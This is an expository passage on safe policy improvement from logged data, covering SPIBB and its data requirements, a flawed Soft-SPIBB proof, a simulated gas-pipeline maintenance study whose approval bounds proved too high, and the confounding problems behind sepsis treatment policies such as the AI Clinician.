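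Splitting the data makes this worse, because each test uses only part of it. *SNPL* (Cho and colleagues, 2025), a method for decisions that affect several outcomes, avoids the split by adding random noise to the choice of policy. The noise limits how closely the choice can fit the data, so the same data can also be used for the test.

Chittepu and colleagues use the two-stage procedure for language models trained on human feedback. They first train the model to be helpful under a stricter limit on harm than the actual one, to leave some room for error, and then test it against the actual limit on separate data. A language model can answer test prompts before any customer uses it, so this test avoids the importance weights that make the pipeline's case difficult.

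### Copying the existing policy where data are scarce

A whole-policy test can reject a large improvement because of a few badly recorded situations. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, make the decision separately for each action in each state. Their method, SPIBB, works as follows:

1. Count how often the logs contain each action in each state.
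2. Wherever the count is below a threshold N, copy the existing policy's probability for that action.
3. In each state, give all the remaining probability to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated return. The estimates come from a model fitted to the logs.
4. Recalculate the estimates for the new policy and repeat until nothing changes.

The expert rule for a moderately corroded pipe shows the effect. Suppose the logs contain 1,000 decisions in this state, N is 100, and the model ranks pigging above inhibitor.

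| Action | Existing policy | Times in the logs | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inhibitor | 0.75 | 750 | 0 |
| Pigging | 0.15 | 150 | 0.90 |
| Do nothing | 0.04 | 40 | 0.04 |
| Coating | 0.04 | 40 | 0.04 |
| Replacement | 0.02 | 20 | 0.02 |

SPIBB needs no importance weights, and with little data it returns a policy close to the existing one. But it also preserves the existing policy's rare mistakes. If doing nothing is dangerous here, the new policy will still do nothing 4% of the time, unless a hazard zone or a shield removes that action first.

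Laroche and colleagues also tested a variant that can lower the probability of a rarely recorded action but not raise it. It did better in most of their experiments and was usually safer, but the proof of safety does not cover it.

### How much data the guarantee needs

SPIBB's theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected return is at most ζ below the existing one's, where

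ζ = (4V / (1 − γ)) × √((2/N) × ln(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ)) − I

Here V is the largest possible size of the expected return, γ is the discount factor, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. I is the new policy's advantage over the existing one in the fitted model. Since nobody knows I before training, a cautious planner sets it to zero and solves for N:

N = (32V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²)) × ln(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ)

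*More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) gives the same formula. With 25 states, four actions, a discount factor of 0.95, a maximum value of 1, a permitted loss of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the first factor is 1,280,000 and the logarithm is about 25.6. N, the number of times the logs must record an action in a given state, is therefore about 32.8 million. If only one action in a state has been recorded that often, SPIBB cannot change the policy there, because all the remaining probability goes back to that action. The logs would therefore need at least about 66 million decisions in a single state before SPIBB could change anything.

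Laroche and colleagues used values of N between about 5 and 20 in many of their experiments. One of these was a grid task with 25 states, four actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and values between 0 and 1. At N = 20, the theorem's bound on the loss is about 128, which guarantees nothing because the loss cannot exceed 1.

The evidence for small values of N is therefore experimental. In the grid task, the existing policy scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated new logs and trained new policies 100,000 times. Ordinary learning improved the average score but fairly often produced terrible policies, because some actions appeared only once or twice in the logs and happened to turn out well. With SPIBB, even the average of the worst 1% of runs stayed at or above the existing policy's score, except for a slight shortfall when N was low and the logs held only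 ten episodes.

In a helicopter simulation with continuous measurements, ordinary learning produced policies that did worse on average than the existing one. A version of SPIBB for neural networks improved the average at every N from 1 upwards, and improved the worst tenth of runs when N was about 8 or more. These results are encouraging, but they don't show which N a company should choose for its own system. A company with only logs can't try several values in a simulator as researchers can.

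SPIBB also helps less when the existing policy is poor. On random decision problems with a bad existing policy, ordinary learning was safe and performed better than SPIBB, which changed the policy too little when data were scarce.

The theorem assumes that the existing policy is a written rule. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) extends it to cases where analysts must estimate the policy from logs, such as records of decisions by a company's engineers or a hospital's doctors. Estimating the policy increases both the permitted loss and the chance of error. In the example above, if the chance of error may rise from 5% to 10%, 10,000 logged episodes would add 5 to the permitted loss, on a scale where the best value is 1. Keeping the addition to 0.1 would take about 25 million episodes. Simão and colleagues found that estimating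 the policy made little difference to performance in practice, which again suggests that the method usually performs far better than the bounds guarantee.

### A proof that did not hold

Soft-SPIBB, a 2019 variant of SPIBB, replaces the fixed threshold with a graded limit. The new policy may change any action's probability, but by less where there is less data. Its inventors claimed that it was provably safe, and later papers repeated the claim.

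*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) showed that the proof relies on a false assumption, that the average uncertainty at the next step is less than 1/γ times the uncertainty at the current one, where γ is the discount factor. The uncertainty of an action is inversely proportional to the square root of its count in the logs. Suppose an action leads to one of two final states with equal probability, and the logs contain 100 uses of it and 50 visits to each final state. The uncertainty then rises from 0.100 to 0.141, a factor of 1.41. With γ = 0.95, the assumption requires a factor of less than about 1.05.

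Branching of this kind is common, so this case is not unusual. Scholl and colleagues searched the random decision problems that the inventors had used as a benchmark. For discount factors above 0.6, they found no combination of existing policy and data that met the assumption everywhere.

Their correction adds a second condition. In every state, the new policy must favour actions whose recorded returns are, on average, at least as high as those of the actions the existing policy chooses. The corrected proof also requires the recorded returns for each action in each state to be independent. That is hard to achieve with one long run, because returns measured from neighbouring steps share most of their rewards.

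In tests on two benchmarks, Soft-SPIBB did slightly better than the corrected version, and the failed proof does not show that it is dangerous. But an approver who had accepted it because of its guarantee would have relied on a proof that does not hold.

The review upheld SPIBB's own theorem, but Scholl and colleagues found it unusable. Their example was the task of keeping a boat near a waterfall, with 25 states and five actions. They calculated that limiting the loss to 8 points, when the existing policy earns about 30, requires an N of 1,832,114 for δ = 0.05. The formula gives about 2.07 million for that δ, and the printed figure matches δ = 0.95. Either number is too large for such a small problem, and they left SPIBB out of the test.

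The experiments tested the corrected Soft-SPIBB, with two ways of measuring uncertainty, and DUIPI, an older method that estimates the variance of each action's value. The table shows the average return in the worst 1% of 10,000 runs. The existing policy earned 29.5.

| Logged steps | Corrected Soft-SPIBB (Hoeffding) | Corrected Soft-SPIBB (Maurer–Pontil) | DUIPI | DUIPI's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
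| 10,000 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 26.5 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

The lower bound for both versions of Soft-SPIBB was 21.5 at every dataset size, because the user fixes the permitted loss in advance. An approver who insisted on no loss could never have approved them, even though their worst runs beat the existing policy. DUIPI's bound reached the existing policy's return at 100,000 steps and far exceeded it at 500,000. However, DUIPI ignores correlations between errors in different states and assumes the errors are normally distributed. All the bounds held in every run, which suggests that the strict bounds are too loose.

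### Using known structure to need less data

SPIBB needs so much data partly because of the term 2^|S|, which allows for an action that could lead to any state. Wienhöft and colleagues remove this term by treating an action with many possible results as a chain of two-way branches. Only the proof uses these chains, so the program does not have to build them. The logarithm becomes ln(8|S|²|A|²/δ), so N grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of in proportion to it.

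For the 25-state example, this lowers N from 32.8 million to 18.3 million, and a sharper formula from the same paper lowers it to about 13.3 million. The reduction is much larger for bigger systems. With 1,000 states, N falls from about 900 million to 28 million even without the sharper formula.

*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) goes further by using what engineers already know about a system. If the same component fails with the same unknown probability in twenty different situations, the method can pool the logs from all twenty, so ten visits to each count as 200. The user has to know which probabilities are equal, but not their values.

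They also remove some actions before looking at any data. If the best possible result of one action is worse than what the agent could guarantee by acting differently, no good policy needs that action. A more thorough version of this check was impractical. On a small grid, one program took six hours to find that one action in one state could not be removed, and another had not finished after twelve.

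Engelen and colleagues tested the methods on five simulated tasks, repeating each 1,024 times, usually with N = 200. Sharing counts reduced the data needed by a factor of more than 100 in a grid task and in a rock-paper-scissors game against a biased opponent. Removing actions gave a similar gain in a taxi task and Pac-Man, but had no effect in the other three tasks.

These gains come with a new risk, because one wrong estimate now affects every situation that shares it. In three of the tasks, some runs ended up worse than the existing policy, and the drops were larger with shared counts than with ordinary SPIBB. All the drops stayed within the permitted loss, but that loss was about 2,895 points in the taxi task, so staying within it means little. Raising N to 1,000 reduced the drops in rock-paper-scissors. Even if sharing counts reduced the number of visits needed a hundredfold, the strict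 requirement in the 25-state example would still exceed 100,000 visits. The guarantee also applies only if the components actually fail at the same rate.

### Referring individual cases

Where the data don't settle which treatment is better, a policy can decline to choose. Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, develop this idea for a single decision between two treatments:

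1. Divide the data in half, and use the first half to find the policy with the highest estimated benefit.
2. Collect all the policies whose estimated benefit is too close to tell apart from the best one.
3. From each of these, make a policy that abstains wherever it disagrees with the best one.
4. Use the second half of the data to choose among the abstaining policies.

Suppose the best policy operates on patients under 60 and a close rival operates on those under 65. The combined policy would operate on everyone under 60, refer patients aged 60 to 64 to a doctor, and operate on nobody aged 65 or over. This keeps the benefit for all the patients on whom the good policies agree, which a rule that rejects the whole policy would lose.

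Step 4 scores each abstention, which refers the patient to a doctor, as the average result of the two treatments plus a small bonus, p. With the bonus, the shortfall from the best non-abstaining policy shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of patients, so four times as much data cuts it to about a quarter. Without the bonus, the same increase only halves it. The faster rate therefore depends partly on the score given to abstentions. If the doctor's results on referred patients are worse than that score, the calculation overstates how well the policy performs.

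The guarantee also assumes that every patient had a reasonable chance of receiving either treatment, and that the records include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Halving the smallest such chance quadruples the bound on the shortfall. Sawarni and colleagues also apply abstention to safe policy improvement, but a one-time decision is much simpler than a maintenance schedule, where each choice changes the state in which the next one is made.

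*Conformal Policy Control* is meant for a finished policy, such as one from a supplier. It uses data from a safe existing policy to work out how far the new one may depart from it without exceeding a risk level the user chose.

### What a refusal costs

All these rules keep the existing policy as the safe choice when the evidence is weak. This protects against bad policies but also delays good ones. How often it delays them depends on the amount of data and on the margin, which is the loss per episode that the approver is willing to risk.

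Suppose that the difference between the policies, as measured from single episodes, has a standard deviation of 30. The approver accepts the new policy if the 95% lower bound on the average difference is no lower than minus the margin. If the average follows a bell curve, the chances of approval are:

| True advantage per episode | 25 episodes, margin 0 | 25 episodes, margin 5 | 100 episodes, margin 0 | 100 episodes, margin 5 |
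|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 51% | 80% | 95% | over 99% |
| 0 | 5% | 21% | 5% | 51% |
| −5 | under 1% | 5% | under 0.1% | 5% |

With 25 episodes and no margin, the rule rejects about half of the policies that would earn 10 more per episode. If the company runs 1,000 episodes before the next review, it forgoes 10,000 for each of those rejections. Wrongly approving a policy that earns 5 less would lose it 5,000 over the same period, so a margin of 5 may be sensible here. That margin would be a poor choice if the lower return came from burst pipes, and the approver should set a separate limit for those.

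The choice of bound matters as much as the margin. In Thomas and colleagues' experiments, the bootstrap allowed improvements with as few as 50 episodes, while the strict bound needed several hundred. An owner who uses the strict bound has to run the old policy for the extra episodes. This delay is easier to justify when a bad policy could kill someone than when it would only show customers the wrong advertisement.

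Rejecting a new policy also slows learning, because the rejected policy produces no data and the existing policy's logs add few examples of the actions the new one favours. Smaller steps can help, because each approved policy produces data closer to the policy the team wants. On the mountain car task, with 200 episodes and approximate bounds, a series of approvals reached an average score of 0.70 to 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.6 for a single decision. An approver who uses smaller steps should divide the permitted error among them, for example by testing each of five changes at 99% confidence on fresh data.

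## A full test of one definition: maintaining a gas pipeline

Every deployment rule depends on its lower bound, which nobody can check on a real system until the new policy is running. A simulator makes it possible to check the bound without running the policy on a real system. Mahmoodzadeh Poornaki tested her definition of a trustworthy policy on a simulated gas pipeline. She learned a policy from logs, applied the barriers, estimated the return, approved the policy and then ran it. She did this three times, starting from a different existing policy each time. All three new policies earned more than the ones they replaced, but each earned less than the lower bound used to approve it.

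### The pipe and its logs

The simulated pipe starts new and develops a single patch of corrosion. A physical model calculates each day's corrosion from randomly varying conditions such as temperature, pressure and acidity. The pipe leaks when the corrosion has eaten through 80% of the wall, and it bursts when the gas pressure exceeds what the weakened wall can hold. Without maintenance, it fails after about five years.

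Pigging stops the corrosion for two weeks. Inhibitor slows it by 95% at first, but the effect fades to about half that by the end of the month. Over its five-year life, a coating costs about $13,000 per month of complete protection, while pigging costs $35,000 a month and protects the pipe for only half the month. Coating is therefore by far the cheapest protection for a pipe with years of service ahead.

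In the baseline scenario, the existing policy is the expert rule from the earlier examples. It produced 1,050 episodes for training and 450 for testing, each lasting up to 360 months. Mahmoodzadeh Poornaki discarded training episodes shorter than ten months because her program cut every episode in a training batch to the length of the shortest. This left 994 episodes with 121,109 monthly decisions, an average of about ten years per episode.

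The program trained two small neural networks, one to choose actions and one to estimate their value. Before the main training, the first network learned to imitate the existing policy and the second learned values from the logs. With this pretraining, the average return settled at around 190. Without it, the same networks ended up between 24 and 91, and a method that learned only values reached 53. Each figure is an average of only three simulated episodes, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is large.

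### What the barriers prevented

Mahmoodzadeh Poornaki measured safety by running each policy 50 times in the baseline scenario. Under the existing policy, the pipeline failed six times, with five leaks and one burst. Under the learned policy, it leaked twice without the barriers and never failed with them. The learned policy's average return was 193 without the barriers and 187 with them, and she concludes that they made the policy safer with little loss of return.

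The runs are good evidence that the final policy is safer than the existing one. If the two policies had the same failure rate, all six failures would have occurred under the existing policy only about 1% of the time. The evidence for the barriers is weak. If they made no difference, both leaks would have occurred in the runs without barriers 25% of the time. No failures in 50 runs is also consistent with a true failure rate of up to 5.8%, at 95% confidence.

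She later ran the approved policy another 450 times to measure its return, but didn't report how many of those runs failed. If none had, the upper limit would have dropped to 0.7%. She also gives no failure counts for the other two scenarios, and they can't be worked out from the returns, because a leak at the end of the fourth year and a replacement in the eighth month both give a discounted return of roughly −110.

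The barriers' settings also suggest that they did little. The hazard zone forbids doing nothing or pigging when corrosion is severe, which the text defines as a depth of 60% of the wall thickness. But the formula also requires the corrosion to have reached 60% of its maximum length, which is its length after 40 years without maintenance. Because the length grows steadily with time, this takes at least 24 years, and an untreated pipe fails after about five. The hazard zone would therefore have allowed a policy to do nothing every month until the pipe failed. A ban based on depth alone would have prevented this, because an untreated pipe takes more than a year to go from 60% to 80% depth.

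The unknown zone was an even looser restriction. All three measurements run from 0 to 1, and Mahmoodzadeh Poornaki set the distance threshold θ to 0.87, half of the longest diagonal of the state space. The depth of an untreated pipe grows by only about 0.013 a month, so the third measurement, the corrosion rate, always stays close to zero, and the states lie on an almost flat square. A logged trial of an action near the middle of that square is within about 0.71 of every corner, which is below the threshold, so one such trial is enough to permit that action everywhere. The existing policy took each action some of the time on corroding pipes, so the ban almost certainly blocked nothing.

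A smaller threshold would not have solved the whole problem. The existing policy never does maintenance when corrosion has stopped, for example under a fresh coating. But a newly coated pipe is only about 0.01 away from the same pipe a month earlier, when it was still corroding. The distance rule therefore counts maintenance on the corroding pipe as experience with the coated one. Mahmoodzadeh Poornaki had the existing policy as a written rule and could have used it to make the ban exact, but she used the distance version because written rules are rare in real problems.

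### Three approvals

The test of the return used a confidence level of 90% and had four steps:

1. Divide the 450 test episodes into 90 batches of five. Estimate the new policy's return from each batch, using weighted importance sampling month by month.
2. Calculate three lower bounds from the 90 estimates (Maurer–Pontil, Anderson–Massart and the BCa bootstrap) and keep the highest.
3. Do the same for the existing policy, with plain averages of its returns.
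4. Approve the new policy if both its estimated return and its lower bound are at least as high as the existing policy's.

Mahmoodzadeh Poornaki then repeated the experiment with a better and a worse existing policy. She designed the better one after watching the first approved policy in the simulator, so it uses more pigging and less inhibitor. The worse one does nothing 84% of the time until the corrosion reaches 40% of its maximum length, regardless of its depth.

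| | Better existing policy | Baseline | Poor existing policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing policy's average return | 210 | 44.31 | −93 |
| New policy's estimated return | 304 | 226.56 | 175 |
| Reported 90% lower bound | 296.92 | 223.37 | 150.02 |
| Higher of the two stricter bounds | 103.84 | 26.37 | −22.84 |
| New policy's average over 450 runs | 295.13 | 190.02 | 82.75 |

The new policy passed in every scenario, and replacing the existing policy was the right decision each time, but the bounds were wrong. In the baseline scenario, the average return was 33 points below the bound, or about $330,000 per pipe. An owner who needed a return of at least 200 to justify the change would have approved a policy that didn't provide it.

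Random variation in the final runs could explain only one of the three shortfalls. If the returns of individual runs have a standard deviation of about 150, an average over 450 runs is accurate to within about 14 points. The 2-point shortfall with the better existing policy is well within that margin, but the shortfalls of 33 and 67 points are not. Valid 90% bounds would rarely fail twice in three attempts, and hardly ever by so much.

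The reported lower bound on the poor existing policy's return also looks wrong, because at −90.52 it is higher than the policy's average return of −93. This did not affect the decision, since the new policy's bound was far higher, but an approver should ask for an explanation before relying on the other figures.

### Why the bounds were too high

Part of the problem is choosing the highest of three bounds. If each has a 10% chance of being too high, the chance that at least one is too high can reach 30%. This follows from the same inequality that Thomas used to correct the error rate for repeated approvals. An analyst can avoid this by choosing one bound in advance, or by calculating each at about 97% confidence.

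In this experiment, the bootstrap gave the highest bound every time, so the two stricter bounds never affected the result. *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning* (2022) describes its bootstrap bounds as only approximate because of their error rates. A bootstrap measures how much the 90 batch estimates vary, so it cannot detect an error they all share. In the baseline scenario, the bound was 3 points below the estimate, but the estimate was 37 points too high.

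Mahmoodzadeh Poornaki attributes the errors in the estimates to extreme importance weights. The worse the existing policy is, the more the new policy differs from it, which makes the weights very large or very small. This fits the size of the errors, which grew from 9 to 37 to 92 points as the existing policy got worse, but it doesn't explain their direction. Weighted importance sampling is biased towards the existing policy's return, which was lower than the new policy's in all three scenarios, so the estimates should have been too low on average. All three were too high.

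Another possible explanation is the estimator's procedure as printed in the dissertation (Algorithm 8). For each month, it averages the rewards over only the episodes still running, then adds up the monthly averages. If two equally weighted episodes each earn 5 per month, and one lasts one month and the other two, their returns are 5 and 10, so the undiscounted average is 7.5. The procedure instead gives 5 for each month, a total of 10.

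In effect, the procedure assumes that a failed pipe would have kept earning as much as the surviving ones. It counts the cost of a leak in the month it happens, but not the income lost in later years. The analyst can correct this by keeping finished episodes in the average with a reward of zero and their final weight, which gives 7.5 in the example. The error should be largest when many episodes end early, which also fits the results. With the better existing policy, the new policy had almost no low returns, whereas with the poor one, many of the new policy's returns clustered around −110.

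Algorithm 8 also appears to leave out the last month of every episode, because it includes only months numbered below the episode's length. That month contains the cost of the leak, burst or replacement that ended the episode. If the program did the same, the new policy's estimate left out all failure costs, which the existing policy's average included. Mahmoodzadeh Poornaki published no data with the dissertation, so readers can't tell whether the program followed the printed algorithm.

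The analyst can test for both errors by running the estimator with the existing policy in both roles, which makes every weight 1. In the baseline scenario, the result should be exactly 44.31.

Dividing the calculation by month does avoid comparing a ten-month episode's weight with a 300-month episode's. In *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection*, Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill show how badly whole-episode weights can work when episodes differ in length. In one of their examples, half of the episodes last 2 steps and half last 80. A policy suited to the long episodes had a typical average return of 39.5, but weighted importance sampling typically estimated it at 0.02, because the long episodes had such small weights that they hardly counted. It estimated a much worse policy, which earned about 1.4, at 1.98. Monthly averages avoid this comparison between episodes of different lengths,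 but they need to include the episodes that have ended.

Missing support may also have raised the estimates. The new policy's network gives every action a nonzero probability, even on a coated pipe, where the existing policy always does nothing. If it chose replacement 0.5% of the time each month, it would have a 26% chance of replacing a sound pipe over the coating's five years. The logs contain no such replacements, so the estimate would not include their cost. The distance version of the ban on untried actions does not prevent this problem, although Mahmoodzadeh Poornaki relies on the ban to do so.

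These causes are hard to separate without the program and the data. The averaging error and the missing final rewards are the most likely causes, because both would push the estimates in the direction observed. Extreme weights may have added to the error in the poor scenario, but they are not enough to explain all three.

### Would stricter bounds have worked better?

The Maurer–Pontil and Anderson–Massart bounds were below the new policy's actual return in all three scenarios, but they were very loose. Suppose an approver had set a minimum return, as Thomas and colleagues do, and had chosen the existing policy's average as that minimum. Using the higher of these two bounds, the approver would have rejected the new policy in the baseline scenario (a bound of 26.37 against a minimum of 44.31) and in the scenario with the better existing policy (103.84 against 210), even though it was better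 than the existing policy in both. The approver would have accepted the new policy only in the poor scenario.

The strict bounds were also not guaranteed to hold here, because they limit the average of the batch estimates, and a weighted estimate from five episodes can be biased. More batches would not remove that bias, although larger ones would reduce it. The bounds held because they were loose enough to include errors they were not designed to cover.

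The bounds also depend on the range of possible returns, which Mahmoodzadeh Poornaki set at −898 to 486. The lower limit represents a pipe that receives no maintenance for four years and then bursts. A pipe that received inhibitor every month over the same period and then burst would have a return of about −1,400. Widening the range to include that case would have made the bounds even looser.

Some of the looseness may come from a calculation error. In the baseline scenario, the existing policy's Maurer–Pontil bound was −181.41, or 226 points below its average. With 90 batches, the width of the range accounts for 109 of those points. The other 117 would require the batch averages to have a standard deviation of about 450, but the bootstrap bound from the same batches implies only about 60. The printed figures would fit roughly 50 batches. With 90, the new policy's strict bound in the baseline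 scenario would be about 110, which is above the existing policy's average, so the approver would have rejected only one good policy.

Comparing two lower bounds is also a weak test. Doroudi and colleagues describe a safer rule, which compares one policy's lower bound with the other's upper bound. If we use the printed Maurer–Pontil figures and assume that each upper bound is as far above the average as the lower bound is below it, this rule would have rejected all three new policies. In the baseline scenario, for example, the existing policy's upper bound would have been about 270, above the new policy's lower bound.

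A direct bound on the difference between the policies' returns would have been less wasteful but would not have corrected the estimates. If the estimator overstates the new policy's return, it also overstates the difference.

### Comparison with a simple schedule

Mahmoodzadeh Poornaki calls the baseline policy relatively good in one passage but says in another that she deliberately made it imprudent, so beating it may prove little. A fixed maintenance schedule is a more demanding comparison.

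An owner who coats the new pipe at once and again every five years, and does nothing else, would get a return of about 315. The pipe would never corrode, so it should survive all 30 years. After discounting, its monthly rewards total about 487 and the six coatings cost about 172. All three new policies returned less. The one learned from the better logs returned 295, the baseline policy 190 and the third 83.

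*Condition-Based Maintenance with Reinforcement Learning for Dry Gas Pipeline Subject to Internal Corrosion* (Mahmoodzadeh, Wu and colleagues, 2020) had already found a similar schedule by trial and error. Its agent could experiment freely for 1,000 episodes in an almost identical simulator, and it learned to wait until the corrosion was moderately severe and then coat the pipe every five years. It had no failures in 20 test runs of 24 years each, although that result alone is consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%.

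The agent's choices also depended on the reward for each month of survival, which was 7 in that study and 5 in the dissertation. When Mahmoodzadeh and colleagues reduced this reward to 1, the agent began with frequent inhibitor treatments and its average monthly cost rose by about half, though the pipe still survived every run. An approver who sees only the final policy would not know how much it depends on a number the designers chose, so results for several values of the reward would be useful.

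## When logged data mislead: policies for treating patients

Mahmoodzadeh Poornaki ran the approved policies in a simulator and found that her lower bounds were too high. Researchers who learn treatment policies from hospital records can rarely check their results this way. They have to evaluate a policy on the records, where it can score well for reasons that have little to do with good treatment.

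### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a severe infection that causes organs to fail. Doctors in intensive care treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give and when. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that learned a dosing policy from past cases.

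The development data covered 17,083 admissions to five intensive care units at one American teaching hospital. Komorowski and colleagues divided up to 72 hours of each patient's stay into four-hour steps. They used 48 variables, such as vital signs and laboratory results, to sort each step into one of 750 states. The policy could choose among five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor, for a total of 25 actions. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

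The researchers trained 500 versions of the policy and kept the one with the highest 95% lower bound on estimated return, which they calculated using weighted importance sampling and the bootstrap. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals, a sensible precaution because the best of 500 versions may have scored well partly by chance. The estimated return there was 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the doctors. Mortality was also lowest among patients who received roughly the doses the AI would have recommended. The paper described the AI's treatment choices as reliably better on average than the doctors', but said the system still needed clinical trials.

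### Why giving no treatment looked best

A few months earlier, three of the same researchers had co-written a warning about this kind of evidence. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) trained sepsis policies on records from the same hospital database and examined what the estimates were based on.

The test set contained 3,855 patients, but on average only 25 had received exactly the treatments that the learned policy would have chosen. The other patients had a weight of zero. Those 25 also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Short stays are easier to match because the doctor and the policy have fewer chances to disagree.

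With one of the weighted estimators, the best policy appeared to be never giving fluids or vasopressors. The only patients who match that policy are those whose doctors saw no need for either treatment, and most of them were never in great danger. Estimates from a fitted model put the learned policy's value at about 70, even though, with the discounting used, saving every patient would have been worth only about 50 unless stays also became much shorter.

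Gottesman and colleagues also tested the argument that patients do best when their doses match the policy's. They plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses, and mortality was lowest where the gap was zero. But they got similar curves for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, so almost any policy that recommends low doses will appear to match the survivors. The same objection applies to the AI Clinician's evidence on matching doses.

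The learned policies also tended to recommend very little treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. Because the records contained almost no minimally treated cases for comparison, the program rated minimal treatment above aggressive treatment, which had known bad results.

### The dispute over the AI Clinician

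Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed a similar oddity in the AI Clinician's own results. In most of the 500 versions, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors. The researchers argued that the evaluation method ignores difficult cases. A patient who dies despite good care lowers the doctors' score but barely affects the AI's score if the AI would have chosen a different treatment.

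They also built their own version of the system and plotted its recommendations for one patient. For much of a 15-hour period, the patient's blood pressure was below the recommended minimum and their version advised no treatment.

In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that their system was a proof of concept and far from ready for use on patients. They objected that the rebuilt version used a different model and a much smaller group of patients, all of whom had received both drugs, and that one patient proves nothing. Their reply is a fair answer to the blood pressure example.

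Their reply about the evaluation is less convincing. They agreed that the score for giving no drugs reflects only the healthiest patients, but argued that the AI policy could not have benefited in the same way because it gives more vasopressor than doctors do. This shows that the AI had not simply learned to withhold drugs, but its score could still come from an unrepresentative group, because the evaluation gives little or no weight to patients whose doctors departed from the policy, whatever the policy recommends.

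Komorowski and colleagues also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the recorded decisions matched the AI's recommendation. In the other 237 states, almost a third of the total, 5% or fewer matched. Their model of patients predicted a mortality of 22.47% under the doctors' decisions, close to the actual 22.5%, but this is weak evidence about how a different policy would perform.

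### Confounding

How ill patients are affects how much treatment they get, which causes a problem that more data cannot solve. A confounder is a factor that affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome. In this invented example, 1,000 patients are either severely or mildly ill, and doctors treat most of the severe cases.

| Group | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 400 | 160 | 40% |
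| Severe, untreated | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Mild, treated | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Mild, untreated | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| All treated | 500 | 165 | 33% |
| All untreated | 500 | 90 | 18% |

Treatment lowers the death rate in both groups, yet treated patients as a whole die almost twice as often as untreated patients. If the records do not include severity, an analyst would estimate that treating nobody would cut the overall death rate from 25.5% to 18%. In fact it would rise to 30%, the average of the two groups' death rates without treatment, 50% and 10%. Even with a million patients, the estimate would still be 18%, with a very narrow confidence interval.

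If the records include severity, the analyst can compare equally ill patients and get the right answer. Intensive care records contain a great deal about severity, but not everything that matters. Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control*, found that their sepsis policy consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death. Doctors had given these patients vasopressors only about 40% of the time, and much less often in the last ten hours of life. One reason is that families, after talking to the doctors, often decide to stop intensive treatment. The data did not include those decisions, so a program trained on the data could wrongly treat the lack of vasopressors as the cause of death.

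When analysts suspect a hidden confounder, they can calculate how much difference it could make. Suppose doctors on the ward judge that every patient in the example had between a 20% and an 80% chance of going untreated. Each untreated patient then represents between 1.25 and 5 patients (1 divided by the chance). The 90 deaths among untreated patients represent between 113 and 450 deaths per 1,000, so the death rate if no one were treated could be from 11% to 45%.

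This range includes the true figure of 30%, and it would stop the analyst from claiming that withholding treatment saves lives. However, it cannot show whether withholding treatment is better or worse than current practice. The limits of 20% and 80% come from the doctors' judgement, and if those limits are wrong, the range may not include the true figure.

The E-value is a related measure. It is the smallest strength of association that a hidden factor would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain the whole result. For a ratio of death rates RR, it is

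E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In the example, RR is 33/18, or 1.83, so the E-value is 3.1. Severe illness is four times as common among treated patients as among untreated ones, and it multiplies the risk of death by at least five. Both ratios exceed 3.1, so severe illness is strong enough to explain the result. The E-value measures how strong a confounder would have to be, but it can't show whether one exists.

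### Four hazards in treating sepsis

Analysts can test a policy without estimating survival by checking whether it makes choices that doctors consider dangerous. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) did this for the AI Clinician, which three of them had helped to create. They used expert opinion and published research to define four unsafe choices, then counted them among 984,269 recorded decision points. Pressures are in millimetres of mercury.

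| Unsafe choice | Cases at risk | Doctors made the unsafe choice |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid, with blood pressure below 55 | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| Maximum vasopressor, with blood pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| No fluid, with low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| Maximum fluid, with normal blood pressure and signs of fluid overload | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

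In total, the doctors made 21,489 unsafe choices and the original AI Clinician made 20,079. The AI did significantly better on three of the hazards. The difference was not statistically significant for the third hazard in the table, which had the fewest cases.

Festor and colleagues then retrained the AI with what they call safety constraints. The number of unsafe choices fell to 18,929, 12% below the doctors' total. The new policy gave low doses of vasopressor more often, probably because it left fewer cases of low blood pressure untreated.

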